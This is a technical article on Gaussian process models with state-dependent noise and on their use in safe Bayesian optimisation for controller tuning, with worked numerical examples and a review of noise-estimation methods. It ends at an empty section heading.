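# Gaussian process models with state-dependent noise in safe learning and exploration

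## Gaussian processes, noise and safe exploration

A Gaussian process (GP) is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from a limited number of measurements and gives a variance for each prediction. Engineers use GPs to tune machines because trials on real hardware take time and cause wear, and with a GP a few dozen trials can be enough. The standard GP assumes that all measurements are equally noisy, but on many machines the noise level depends on the settings. A heteroscedastic GP models this dependence.

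In *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, König, Ozols and colleagues (2023) tuned four controller gains for a positioning axis used in semiconductor manufacturing: one on the position error, two on the velocity error, and a feedforward gain that speeds up the response to a planned acceleration. Some combinations make the axis unstable or cause it to vibrate, and even one trial with excessive vibration is unacceptable during operation. Other combinations keep the axis stable but give inconsistent tracking errors. Over ten runs with identical gains, the errors vary more at some settings than at others, depending mostly on the feedforward gain. Tuning the axis therefore requires learning two unknown functions, tracking error and vibration, and the noise in at least the tracking error measurements depends on the gains.

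In symbols, let x be the setting (here the four gains), f(x) the true value of the quantity of interest at that setting, and y a single measurement of it:

y = f(x) + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance r.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of 110 studies on real hardware, describes controller tuning in this form. The function f is the average performance over many runs. The noise ε includes whatever differs between runs at the same setting, such as disturbances or a slightly different starting position. Tuning requires only the ability to try a setting and score the result, not equations for the machine.

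### What a Gaussian process predicts

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property is that the function values at any finite collection of settings follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients fix that distribution: a prior mean, which users usually set to zero or a constant, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). The kernel carries the assumption that makes learning possible, namely that similar settings perform similarly. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

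k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where s² is the variance of f before any measurement and ℓ is the lengthscale, the distance over which function values stay strongly related. A short lengthscale describes a function that can change quickly, so a measurement tells the user little about settings further off.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two gains of a small quadrotor, each over the range −0.6 to 0.1. They set the lengthscale to 0.05 for both gains because they expected that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 could alter performance greatly. Their kernel came from the Matérn family, which allows rougher functions than the squared exponential. Under this kernel, the performances of two settings that differ in only one gain have a correlation of about 0.48 if the difference is 0.05, and about 0.14 if it is 0.1.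 One flight therefore gives the model almost no information about gains outside a small neighbourhood of those tested.

Suppose now that someone has taken n measurements at settings x₁, …, xₙ. Let y be the list of readings, Kₙ the n × n table of kernel values between the measured settings, kₙ(x) the list of kernel values between a new setting x and each measured one, and I the identity matrix. With a prior mean of zero and the same noise variance r everywhere, the predicted mean and variance at x are

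μ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + rI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + rI)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. Readings close to x tend to get more weight, and a larger r shrinks the prediction towards the prior because noisy readings are less reliable. The variance is its prior value k(x, x) minus an amount that depends on how close the measured settings are to x and how noisy a measurement is.

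The readings y appear in the first formula but not the second. Once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the posterior variance therefore depends only on where the measurements were taken. If two engineers try the same ten settings on different machines, using the same kernel and the same r, their posterior variances will be identical at every setting, even if one engineer's readings lie on a smooth curve and the other's jump about wildly. Their predicted means will differ.

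However, the kernel's parameters and r are often unknown in practice. Stenger and colleagues explain that practitioners usually choose the values that make the observed readings most probable. Erratic readings can then raise the estimate of r, and with it the variance. Because r is a single number, this increase applies over the whole domain, including regions where the machine behaves steadily. The estimate can also be poor when there are few measurements, and the review recommends adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values, for instance from repeated runs at one setting before tuning starts.

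### Ignorance and scatter

The posterior variance σ²(x) describes uncertainty about the true value f(x), and more data reduce it. The noise variance r describes the scatter of repeated readings at one setting. More data improve the estimate of r but do not reduce the scatter itself. The predictive variance of the next reading is the sum of the two, σ²(x) + r.

If a Gaussian process has a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of r = 0.25, and all n measurements are taken at one setting, the posterior variance at that setting is r/(n + r).

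| Measurements at x | Posterior variance σ²(x) | Noise variance r | Variance of the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.2525 |

After a hundred runs, the engineer knows the average performance at this setting almost exactly but can still predict the next run only to within a standard deviation of 0.5. A larger r would also make the posterior variance fall more slowly, so scatter affects the speed of learning. But more data reduces only the uncertainty about the average, because the scatter comes from the machine and the way it is measured.

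Uncertainty about f varies over the domain in every GP, homoscedastic or not. People who confuse the quantities above often say that a standard GP has the same uncertainty everywhere and that a heteroscedastic one is needed to let it vary. In a plot of a standard GP, the band around the predicted mean is narrow near the measurements and widens in the gaps between them. With the squared exponential kernel and the numbers above, one measurement reduces the posterior variance to 0.2 at the measured setting and to about 0.71 one lengthscale away, and leaves it at practically 1 three lengthscales away. The homoscedastic model does assume constant noise, so if an engineer measures a steady region and an erratic region equally densely, it shows bands of equal width in both.

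In the drone experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the noise standard deviation to 10% of the starting controller's performance. The sensors were accurate, so the noise term mostly represented small differences in the drone's starting position. Using a single value for all gains assumes that the same offset in starting position affects the score equally under every controller. That may have been close enough over the region they explored, but they did not design the experiment to check this.

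### Exploring without leaving the safe set

Bayesian optimisation uses a probabilistic model to choose successive trials. Its ordinary versions look for settings that could be good according to the model, and they can choose unsafe ones. A widely used rule, GP-UCB, picks the setting with the highest optimistic estimate μ(x) + βσ(x), where the confidence multiplier β is the number of posterior standard deviations added to the mean. On the drone, this rule would have started with both gains at 0.1, which makes the drone unstable. That corner of the parameter space is furthest from the known controller, so the model's uncertainty is greatest there.

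Safe exploration requires the true value f(x) to stay on the permitted side of a threshold h at every setting tried. This is stricter than ordinary constrained optimisation, which permits violations along the way as long as the final answer satisfies the constraint. Most later work builds on SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. In the original version, f is both the quantity to maximise and the safety constraint, so a setting is safe when f(x) ≥ h. Later versions, including the one on the positioning axis, model the constraint with a separate GP.

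The user starts SafeOpt with at least one setting already known to be safe, typically an existing controller that works badly but does no damage. SafeOpt then proceeds in rounds.

1. The GP gives a lower and an upper confidence bound at every setting, lcb(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and ucb(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x). SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the bounds can only tighten as rounds pass.
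2. The safe set grows outward from settings that already belong to it. Suppose that f can change by at most L per unit of distance. A new setting x′ then qualifies if some safe x satisfies lcb(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them. With h = 0, L = 2 and a lower bound of 0.6 at x, everything within a distance of 0.3 qualifies.
3. Within the safe set, SafeOpt marks the possible maximisers: settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound found anywhere in the set. All others are already out of the running.
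4. It also marks the possible expanders. These are safe settings where a favourable result, as high as the upper bound allows, would certify at least one setting outside the current safe set.
5. The next trial goes to the possible maximiser or expander with the widest confidence interval.

Step 4 distinguishes SafeOpt from a simpler method that applies the GP-UCB rule inside the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared the two on 100 random functions, with 100 safe starting points for each. The simpler method sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it skipped unpromising settings at the edge of the safe set, where measurements would have shown that better settings were safe. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average. Both very rarely sampled below the threshold, whereas unrestricted GP-UCB did so repeatedly. The results were similar on recorded muscle responses from rats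 with spinal cord injuries, where 351 stimulations covered 126 electrode configurations. The random functions came from the same GP that the algorithm used, so the kernel was correct and that test confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only a near-best setting among those SafeOpt can reach through a chain of steps certified as safe. If dangerous gains separate two safe regions and the starting controller lies in the worse one, SafeOpt may never reach the better one.

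On the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a variant that drops the constant L and counts a setting as safe when the lower bound on its performance is above the threshold. They had to set the threshold somewhat below the starting controller's performance, because otherwise no neighbouring setting could have qualified. With β = 2, the first trials stayed close to the starting gains, later ones spread out coarsely to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones refined the optimum. None of the 30 trials fell below the threshold, although the search grid of 10,000 combinations included many that would certainly have crashed the drone. This result comes from one tuning run with two gains, and the researchers chose the kernel parameters by hand to be cautious.

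*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies the scheme to an agent moving between physical states, rather than to controller settings. The agent cannot jump to the next point of interest, so the safe set contains only states that it can reach safely and from which it can safely return.

### What the safety guarantee assumes

A confidence bound protects the machine only if the true function lies within it. SafeOpt guarantees safety across all trials jointly with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses the failure probability δ. The guarantee applies to the true value f(x), so an individual noisy reading can still fall below the threshold. For this guarantee, Sui and colleagues assume that f is smooth in two senses and that the noise has a known bound.

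The first smoothness assumption is the constant L from step 2, known as a Lipschitz constant. It is hard to supply because it requires knowing the steepest slope of a function that nobody has yet measured. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, describe it as a difficult parameter to tune in practice. Several later methods use only the confidence bounds, as the drone experiment did.

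The other assumption limits the norm of f in the kernel's function space, which mathematicians call a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains the functions that one can build by adding up weighted copies of the kernel, each centred on a different point, together with the limits of such sums. The norm ‖f‖ measures how much weight the construction takes. A gentle hill needs little. A function that rises and falls sharply within one lengthscale needs large weights of opposite sign side by side, and its norm is large. For kernels that depend only on the distance between settings, such as the two above, a bound on the norm also limits how fast the function can change. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use this relation in place of a separate Lipschitz constant:

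|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′))).

If f has a norm of 2 under a squared exponential kernel with unit variance, a step of one tenth of a lengthscale can change f by at most about 0.2.

The norm also enters the confidence multiplier. In the formula that Tokmak and colleagues derive, β is the norm of f plus a term that grows with the bounds on the noise in the measurements so far. The first part allows for a function rougher than the data suggest, and the second for readings that mislead. SafeOpt's original formula has the same two concerns in another form. In the notation used here it is

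β = √(2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)),

where B bounds the squared norm, t is the number of the current round and γ is the largest information gain that t measurements could provide. The numbers that come out are enormous. Even with B at zero and γ at just 1, a failure probability of 5% gives a multiplier of about 211 in round ten. Bounds that wide would stop almost any real exploration.

Practitioners therefore set β by hand, and Stenger and colleagues find that most applications fix it at a constant such as 2 or 3. They warn that this often voids the theoretical guarantee, though it still produces cautious behaviour. If the lower bound is two standard deviations below the mean of a Gaussian prediction, the true value at a single setting has a 2.3% chance of falling below it. Even that figure assumes the right kernel and noise level, and the theorem requires something much stronger, that the bounds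 hold at every setting in every round. The review cites a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues that reported safety violations caused by misspecified GP parameters.

SafeOpt models the noise with one variance for the whole domain, and its theorem requires every measurement error to stay within a single known bound. This condition allows the noise to vary with x, provided that the bound covers the noisiest setting the algorithm might try. But the user then has to treat every measurement as if it came from that setting, so the safe set grows slowly even where the noise is low. Using a typical noise level instead speeds up the search but loses the safety guarantee in the noisier regions.

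Tokmak and colleagues observe that most safe optimisation methods still assume constant noise, although many applications violate this assumption. Stenger and colleagues recommend constant noise as a starting point because it requires estimating only one noise parameter, while a heteroscedastic model usually needs more data to estimate its noise level. For the positioning axis, König and colleagues let the noise variance of the tracking error depend on the gains, but they still used constant noise to model the vibration constraint, which determines which gains are safe to try.

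## What varying noise changes in the predictions

On the positioning axis, tracking errors scatter more at some gains than at others, so no single value of r describes them. Noise can also differ between candidate materials. According to *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015), this happens mostly when the noise comes from making the material rather than from testing a finished sample.

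A heteroscedastic GP replaces the number r with a function r(x), so that a measurement at x has noise variance r(x). The prior on f, including its kernel, stays the same. In practice the user has to estimate r(x) from data, but its effect on the predictions is easiest to see if we assume r(x) is known.

### The noise matrix

Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, put the noise variances of the n measurements on the diagonal of a matrix,

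Rₙ = diag(r(x₁), …, r(xₙ)),

which takes the place of rI in the standard formulas:

μ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + Rₙ)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + Rₙ)⁻¹ kₙ(x)

variance of the next reading at x = σ²(x) + r(x).

The off-diagonal entries of Rₙ are zero because the errors in different measurements are independent. If r(x) is constant, Rₙ equals rI and the model is the standard GP, as *Large-scale Heteroscedastic Regression via Gaussian Process* (2018) points out.

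When the noise varies, the predicted mean gives more weight to readings with less noise. With a prior variance of 1 and a single reading at x, the predicted mean at x is the reading multiplied by 1/(1 + r(x)), which is 0.95 if r(x) is 0.05 and 0.67 if r(x) is 0.5. A less noisy reading also reduces the posterior variance more, from 1 to 0.048 if r(x) is 0.05 but only to 0.33 if r(x) is 0.5.

The last formula adds the scatter of the next reading, as in the standard model. Here r(x) is the noise at the setting the engineer is about to measure, while Rₙ contains the noise at the settings already measured.

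*Fast increased fidelity approximate Gibbs samplers for Bayesian Gaussian process regression* (2020) rearranges the first two formulas into a form that shows the weighting more clearly. If all the measured settings differ, the posterior covariance matrix of f at those settings is (Kₙ⁻¹ + Rₙ⁻¹)⁻¹, and the posterior mean there is this matrix times Rₙ⁻¹y. Each reading is therefore multiplied by 1/r(xᵢ). This factor is ten times as large for a reading with noise variance 0.05 as for one with 0.5, but the final weights differ by less because they also depend on the prior and the other readings.

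The difference in weights matters most when a prediction combines readings of unequal quality. For example, a prediction might lie halfway between a quiet reading (noise variance r = 0.05) and a noisy one (r = 0.5) that are about 1.3 lengthscales apart. With a squared exponential kernel of unit variance, the quiet reading gets a weight of 0.62 and the noisy one 0.36. Using the average noise variance of 0.275 for both readings gives each a weight of 0.47 and raises the typical error of the prediction from 0.46 to 0.49.

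With r(x) fixed, the posterior variance still does not depend on the values of the readings. They affect it only through the estimate of r(x). Menner and Berntorp (2023), in *Gaussian Processes with State-Dependent Noise for Stochastic Control*, illustrate this with samples from a quiet region and a separate noisy one. Their model estimates the noise from how far the readings lie from the predicted mean, so its uncertainty band is narrower in the quiet region, unlike that of a standard GP with a preset noise level.

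### Two settings with one noise level

A small example shows what goes wrong when the noise varies but the model assumes a single noise level. An engineer takes four measurements at each of two settings, which are so far apart that readings at one carry no information about the other. The prior variance is 1, and the noise variance is 0.05 at the quiet setting and 0.5 at the noisy one.

With the correct noise variance r at each setting, the posterior variance after four readings is r/(4 + r), so the standard deviation is 0.11 at the quiet setting and 0.33 at the noisy one. With a pooled noise variance of 0.275, the standard deviation is 0.25 at both.

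The pooled model also predicts a slightly wrong mean. It multiplies the average of the four readings by w = 4/4.275, or about 0.94, where the correct factors are 0.99 and 0.89. The mean squared error of its prediction is

(1 − w)² + w² · r/4,

where r is the true noise variance at that setting. The first term comes from shrinking the true value towards zero, and the second from the scatter that remains in the average of four readings. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.12 and 0.34, very close to the best achievable values of 0.11 and 0.33.

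| | Quiet setting (r = 0.05) | Noisy setting (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior standard deviation with correct noise | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Posterior standard deviation with pooled noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Actual root-mean-square error with pooled noise | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Chance that f(x) lies below μ(x) − 2σ(x), correct noise | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Chance that f(x) lies below μ(x) − 2σ(x), pooled noise | 0.002% | 6.6% |

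The means are almost as good as they could be, but the lower bound is too high at the noisy setting and too low at the quiet one. At the noisy setting, the true value falls below the two-standard-deviation bound almost three times as often as it should. At the quiet setting, the bound is more than twice as far from the mean as necessary. Assuming a constant noise level often causes these errors while leaving the mean roughly right. Safe exploration relies on the lower bound, so it becomes riskier in noisy regions and needlessly cautious in quiet ones.

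Predictions of the next reading have the same problem. The correct standard deviation is 0.25 at the quiet setting and 0.78 at the noisy one, but the pooled model gives 0.58 at both. Its 95% intervals therefore contain practically every reading at the quiet setting but only about 86% at the noisy one. Average coverage across the two settings is about 93%, so an engineer who checked only the overall rate would see little wrong with the model.

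### Why fitting one level gives a compromise

The pooled value of 0.275 is what the usual fitting method would find on average. That method maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the readings after averaging over all the functions that the GP allows. Binois and colleagues show that repeated measurements split its logarithm into a part that depends on the scatter within each setting and a part that depends on the averages. For n readings at m distinct settings, with a fixed kernel and one noise variance r, the scatter part is

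−½ [(n − m) log r + S/r],

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each reading and the average at its own setting. A large r makes the first term costly and a small r makes the second term costly. The best value is r = S/(n − m), the average scatter within settings.

The example has eight readings and two settings, so n − m is 6. The expected value of S is 3 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.65, and dividing by 6 gives 0.275. The part that depends on the averages is also highest at 0.275 in expectation, so it does not shift the result. A real data set of eight readings would give an estimate well above or below this value, because the estimate from the scatter alone has a standard deviation of about 0.2.

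The formula contains only the total S. Two settings with moderate scatter can produce the same total as one quiet and one noisy setting, and a model with a single r cannot represent the difference.

The pooled noise variance also depends on where the engineer measures. Suppose nine settings have a noise variance of 0.05 and one has 0.5, with four readings at each. The pooled value drops to 0.095, and at the noisy setting the true value falls below the lower bound about 19% of the time. A search that starts near a steady controller and gathers most of its data there could have the same problem when it reaches a noisier region.

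Without repeated measurements, the fit can separate noise from changes in f only by comparing neighbouring settings. Potter, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets*, point out that local variation in such data can often be explained as either. They also warn that when the noise varies strongly, a constant-noise fit can weight readings wrongly and distort the kernel parameters. The predicted mean can then become less accurate too. The two-setting example cannot show this because its kernel is fixed.

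### Results on larger data sets

Menner and Berntorp tested their model on a simulated function whose noise variance rises from 0.1 at one end of the domain to 2.0 at the other. With 20 samples, a standard GP overestimated the noise in the lower half of the domain and underestimated it in the upper half. With 100 samples, both models approximated the mean well, but only the state-dependent model recovered the noise. Over 500 simulated data sets, its mean also approached the true function faster than the standard GP's did. The standard GP had a preset noise level, so the test does not show how a GP with a fitted constant noise level would have performed.

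Potter and colleagues compared a model with a fitted constant noise level to one with varying noise, using the same approximation for large data sets in both. With 1,000 readings along a line and a moderately smooth true function, the two models' predicted means had the same average error, 0.039. However, the predicted standard deviation of a reading had a correlation of 0.96 with the true one in the varying-noise model and about zero in the constant-noise model.

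In two dimensions, modelling the noise also improved the mean, reducing its error by 23% to 30% on a grid of 100 × 100 settings, depending on the smoothness of the function. Potter and colleagues attribute this to giving less weight to noisy regions, which also changes the fitted kernel. The constant-noise model's 95% intervals contained between 97% and almost 100% of the readings on this grid, but their widths again had no correlation with the true noise. These results come from simulations with smoothly varying noise, which suits a method that estimates the noise by smoothing.

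The same study shows that letting the noise vary does not guarantee good intervals. On a 50 × 50 grid, Binois and colleagues' hetGP software predicted the mean better than either of the other models. But its 95% intervals contained only 52% to 84% of the readings, while the constant-noise model's contained 95% or more. Potter and colleagues note that hetGP is meant mainly for experiments with repeated measurements, and this grid had none. A constant-noise model would be safer than a varying-noise model that misjudges its uncertainty this badly.

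Binois and colleagues found an advantage for varying noise on a standard data set of 133 accelerations from simulated motorcycle crashes. They fitted a constant-noise model and a varying-noise model to 90% of the data, tested them on the remaining 10%, and repeated this for 300 random splits. The normalised squared error of the mean was 0.28 for both. The negative log density of the test readings also takes the predicted variance into account, and lower is better. It fell from 4.59 with constant noise to 4.26 with varying noise, which means the varying-noise model gave a typical test reading a probability density about 1.4 times as high. The scores varied between splits by nearly as much as this gap, so the advantage on any one split is less certain than the average suggests.

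Predictive intervals matter most when a decision depends on them. Potter and colleagues keep a peak in the signals from a spacecraft's plasma sensor only if its 95% predictive interval excludes zero. If the model assumed constant noise, its intervals could be too wide in quiet stretches, so the rule would discard real peaks, and too narrow in noisy stretches, so it would accept false ones.

### When a constant does little harm

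If the noise varies mildly, the pooled value is close to correct everywhere. With noise variances of 0.25 and 0.30 in the two-setting example, the lower bound at the noisier setting fails 2.7% of the time instead of 2.3%. With only a few dozen trials, a bad estimate of r(x) could easily increase the failure rate by more than that.

Plenty of data also helps, but only in some respects. With 100 readings at each setting instead of four, the pooled model's lower bound at the noisy setting is too high by about 0.04, down from 0.16. An error this small may not matter to someone who mainly wants the mean or keeps a margin above the safety threshold. But the failure rate stays at about 7%, because the correct and pooled standard deviations shrink at nearly the same rate. Predictions of the next reading also improve little, since the wrong r makes up most of their variance. Menner and Berntorp likewise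 find that both models' means converge to the true function as data accumulate, while the standard GP's variance remains wrong.

The user can also set the constant to the highest noise variance in the domain, so r = 0.5 at both settings in the example. The lower bound at the noisy setting is then correct, and the bound at the quiet setting is safe but three times as far from the mean as necessary. Four quiet readings are enough for a standard deviation of 0.11, but the model would need 40 to reach it. In a simulated control task, Menner and Berntorp found that a controller with a cautious constant like this rarely exceeded its speed limits but had higher operating costs than one with state-dependent noise.

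A worst-case noise constant works only if the user knows the worst case, and it becomes more wasteful as the range of noise grows. Binois and colleagues simulated epidemics in a population of 2,000 and counted the new infections. With no one infected at the start, the count is always zero. With a few people infected, the outbreak usually dies out quickly, and with many, it follows almost the same course each time. In between, the outcome varies most, with a standard deviation of up to 86 infections. A constant set at that level would assume the same spread even when no one is infected at the start.

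## How the noise level is learned

Engineers rarely know the noise level r(x) in advance. They could estimate it from the spread of many repeated readings at each setting, but each repeat uses up a trial. Most methods therefore estimate the noise from single measurements at scattered settings, using the residual, which is the difference between a reading and the predicted mean at the same setting.

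Estimating the noise from residuals is circular. Residuals depend on the predicted mean, and the best predicted mean depends on the noise variances, which determine how much weight each reading gets. Suppose one reading lies far from its neighbours. If the model assumes high noise there, the predicted mean stays far from the reading, and the large residual seems to confirm the assumption. Assuming low noise instead pulls the mean towards the reading, and the small residual seems to confirm that assumption too.

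### From residuals to a noise variance

Suppose first that the true function f is known, so that the residual e = y − f(x) is pure noise. Its square is an unbiased but very rough estimate of r(x), with a standard deviation of about 1.4 times r(x). If the noise level changes gradually, smoothing the squares over neighbouring settings reduces the error, and a second GP can do the smoothing.

Most methods fit this second GP to the logarithm of the noise variance, v(x) = log r(x), so that the variance exp(v) is positive even where the GP is negative. The logarithm also allows the second GP to be an ordinary homoscedastic one, because the random error in log e² has the same spread at every setting, whereas the error in e² grows with r(x).

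However, the logarithm introduces a bias. Write the residual as e = √r(x) · z, where z is a standard normal variable. Then

log e² = log r(x) + log z².

z² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Its average is 1, but the average of its logarithm is −(0.577 + log 2), or about −1.27, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The average is negative because the logarithm turns values near zero into large negative numbers. About 8% of readings fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of the true value, so their squared errors are less than a hundredth of r(x).

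A smooth curve m(x) through the values of log e² therefore runs about 1.27 below log r(x), and exponentiating it gives a noise variance that is too small by a factor of 3.56. The corrected estimate is exp(m(x) + 1.27). In the two-setting example of the previous section, the true value at the noisy setting falls below the two-standard-deviation bound 2.3% of the time with the correct noise variance, but about 14% of the time with the uncorrected estimate.

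*Theoretical Analysis of Heteroscedastic Gaussian Processes with Posterior Distributions* (Ito, 2024) gives the general correction for variances calculated from repeated measurements. The correction is again 1.27 for two measurements per setting and falls to 0.27 for five.

In practice the predicted mean is also wrong, which distorts the residuals. For a single isolated reading y with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the predicted mean is 0.8y. The residual is therefore 0.2y, and its expected square is 0.05, a fifth of the true noise variance. The residual is too small because the predicted mean was fitted to the same reading.

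Leaving the reading out of the fit removes this pull. The predicted mean is then zero, the residual is y, and its expected square is 1.25. This is too large, but by a known amount: the posterior variance of f without the reading, which here is 1. Subtracting it gives 0.25. Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026), in *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, combine this step with the logarithmic correction. Their estimate at the i-th measured setting is

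r(xᵢ) ≈ exp(m(xᵢ) + 1.27) − σ²₋ᵢ(xᵢ),

where σ²₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is the posterior variance calculated from all the other readings and m(x) is the second GP's fit to the logarithms of the squared leave-one-out residuals. A small positive floor prevents negative results. The method does not require n separate fits, because one inverse of Kₙ + Rₙ yields all n leave-one-out residuals and their variances.

### Sampling the noise with a second GP

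Maximum likelihood skips the residuals and chooses the noise variances that make the readings most probable. Bishop and Qazaz, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, warn that it gives highly biased results when the noise can vary with the input. For the isolated reading, for example, the estimated noise variance is y² − 1 if this is positive and zero otherwise. The estimate is therefore zero about 63% of the time, although the true value is 0.25.

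A prior on the noise counters this by linking the variances at neighbouring settings. Goldberg, Williams and Bishop (1997), in *Regression with Input-dependent Noise*, used a second GP as this prior, in addition to the GP for f. Let v be the list of log noise variances at the measured settings, with prior mean μ₀ and kernel matrix K_v. Given the readings, the probability of v is proportional to

N(y; 0, Kₙ + diag(exp v)) · N(v; μ₀, K_v),

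where N(y; a, B) is the density at y of a Gaussian with mean a and covariance B. The first factor measures how well the noise variances explain the readings, averaged over all functions f that the first GP allows. The second is small for noise curves that jump about. This formula avoids the circularity because it contains no fitted mean and no residuals.

The distribution of v has no simple formula because v appears inside a matrix inverse and a determinant. Goldberg and colleagues therefore drew samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes small random changes to v and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, the retained values follow the desired distribution. Each sampled noise curve gives a prediction of f, and averaging these predictions accounts for uncertainty about the noise. The sampling can also account for uncertainty about the parameters of both GPs.

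Goldberg and colleagues found that the sampled noise variance closely matched the true variance on a synthetic data set, which is weak evidence that the method is accurate on real machines. The method is also slow. Each proposal requires work on an n × n matrix, where n is the number of data points. This work grows with the cube of n, and a reliable average can take thousands of proposals.

### Alternating between mean and noise

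Kersting, Plagemann and colleagues replaced the samples with a single most likely noise curve in *Most Likely Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression* (2007). Their method starts with a constant-noise GP, estimates the noise from its errors, and fits a second GP to the logarithms of these estimates. It then refits the first GP with the new noise variances and repeats the cycle. Each cycle needs a few matrix inversions instead of thousands of samples. However, the method is not guaranteed to converge, and Menner and Berntorp note that it may oscillate.

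Bloor and colleagues alternate in a similar way and stop after two rounds. They tested this within a reinforcement learning method on a simulated problem with one state variable, where the noise was high for states below about −0.2 and low for states above it. Each of the 20 data sets had 150 random transitions per time step. In the low-noise region, the average error of the learned value function was 0.006 with estimated noise variances, 0.011 with one fitted noise level and 0.147 with a small preset constant. In the half of the domain that contained the high-noise region, the errors were 0.029, 0.035 and 1.26, respectively.

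Letting the noise vary worked better than fitting a constant, but fitting a constant already gave most of the improvement over the preset one. The test also doesn't measure regression alone, because some of the values the GP had to fit were predictions from another GP.

One can also fit the kernel parameters and the noise curve together by maximising a single score, rather than alternating between them. Binois and colleagues do this in hetGP, the software they used on the motorcycle data.

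### Menner and Berntorp's iteration

Menner and Berntorp also alternate between two GPs, but they model the noise variance directly instead of its logarithm. They write it as a preset base variance σ₀² plus a learned correction c(x), which can be negative.

1. Set the correction to zero at every measured setting.
2. Calculate the predicted mean at the measured settings, using σ₀² + c(xᵢ) as the noise variance of the i-th reading.
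3. For each reading, calculate zᵢ = (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))² − σ₀², the amount by which the squared residual exceeds the base variance.
4. Smooth these values with the second GP. The new corrections are Kₙ(Kₙ + σ₀²I)⁻¹z.
5. Return to step 2 until the coefficients (Kₙ + Rₙ)⁻¹y that define the predicted mean hardly change.

The method does not take a logarithm, so it does not need the 1.27 correction. But the residuals in step 3 come from a mean fitted to the same readings, so they tend to be too small. Step 4 also treats the squared residuals as equally reliable. The variance of a squared residual is 8 if the true noise variance is 2, but only 0.02 if the true noise variance is 0.1, so a single value of σ₀² cannot suit both.

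This example uses one isolated reading, a prior variance of 1 and σ₀² = 1. If the reading is 3, the first predicted mean is 1.5 and the squared residual is 2.25, which exceeds σ₀² by 1.25. Smoothing halves this excess to 0.625, so the noise variance rises from 1 to 1.625. In later rounds the noise variance climbs to about 3.05, and the predicted mean falls to 0.74. If the reading is 1 instead, the noise variance drops to about 0.57 and the predicted mean ends at 0.64.

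A reading three times as large thus produces almost the same prediction, because a large value raises the iteration's noise estimate. A single reading is not enough to tell whether f is high or the measurement was noisy. Menner and Berntorp give a similar example and describe the result as more conservative than the standard GP's. It is not cautious in every application, since discounting an unusually low reading as noise is risky when low values are dangerous.

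The method works better with more readings, as in the regression test from the previous section, where its mean converged faster than that of a standard GP with a preset noise level. The true function was f(x) = ½(cos x + 1) for x between 0 and 10, with noise variance 0.1 + 0.19x. Menner and Berntorp also included a GP that knew the true noise curve, to show the fastest the mean could improve. They do not state the standard GP's preset noise level, and a bad choice would by itself slow that GP's convergence.

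Their proof that the iteration converges covers only a much narrower case, where the lengthscale is so short that readings at different settings carry no information about each other and Kₙ becomes the identity matrix. (In their kernel, exp(−l‖x − x′‖²), this happens as l grows, although the paper writes l → 0.) The second GP then cannot smooth across neighbouring settings, so each noise variance depends on a single residual.

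The proof also requires σ₀² to be at least as large as every squared reading. It bounds the correction by

−σ₀²/(1 + σ₀²) ≤ c(xᵢ) ≤ (yᵢ² − σ₀²)/(1 + σ₀²).

Under this requirement the upper bound is zero or negative, so the iteration can only lower the noise variance from its base, and by less than 1. In the regression test, a reading of 3 at the noisy end would be only about two standard deviations from the true value, but it would force σ₀² up to at least 9. The estimated noise variance could then fall no lower than 8.1 anywhere, although the true variance lies between 0.1 and 2. Menner and Berntorp's single-reading example breaks the requirement, since the reading is about 2σ₀ and its square is about 4σ₀².

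The requirement on σ₀² is stronger than necessary for convergence. With Kₙ equal to the identity, each new correction is an increasing function of the previous one and stays within fixed bounds, so a sequence that starts at zero moves in one direction and converges. This argument fails at ordinary lengthscales, where each residual affects the corrections at other settings. Menner and Berntorp say the short lengthscale is unnecessary in practice, but their proof does not cover ordinary lengthscales.

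### Keeping the uncertainty about the noise

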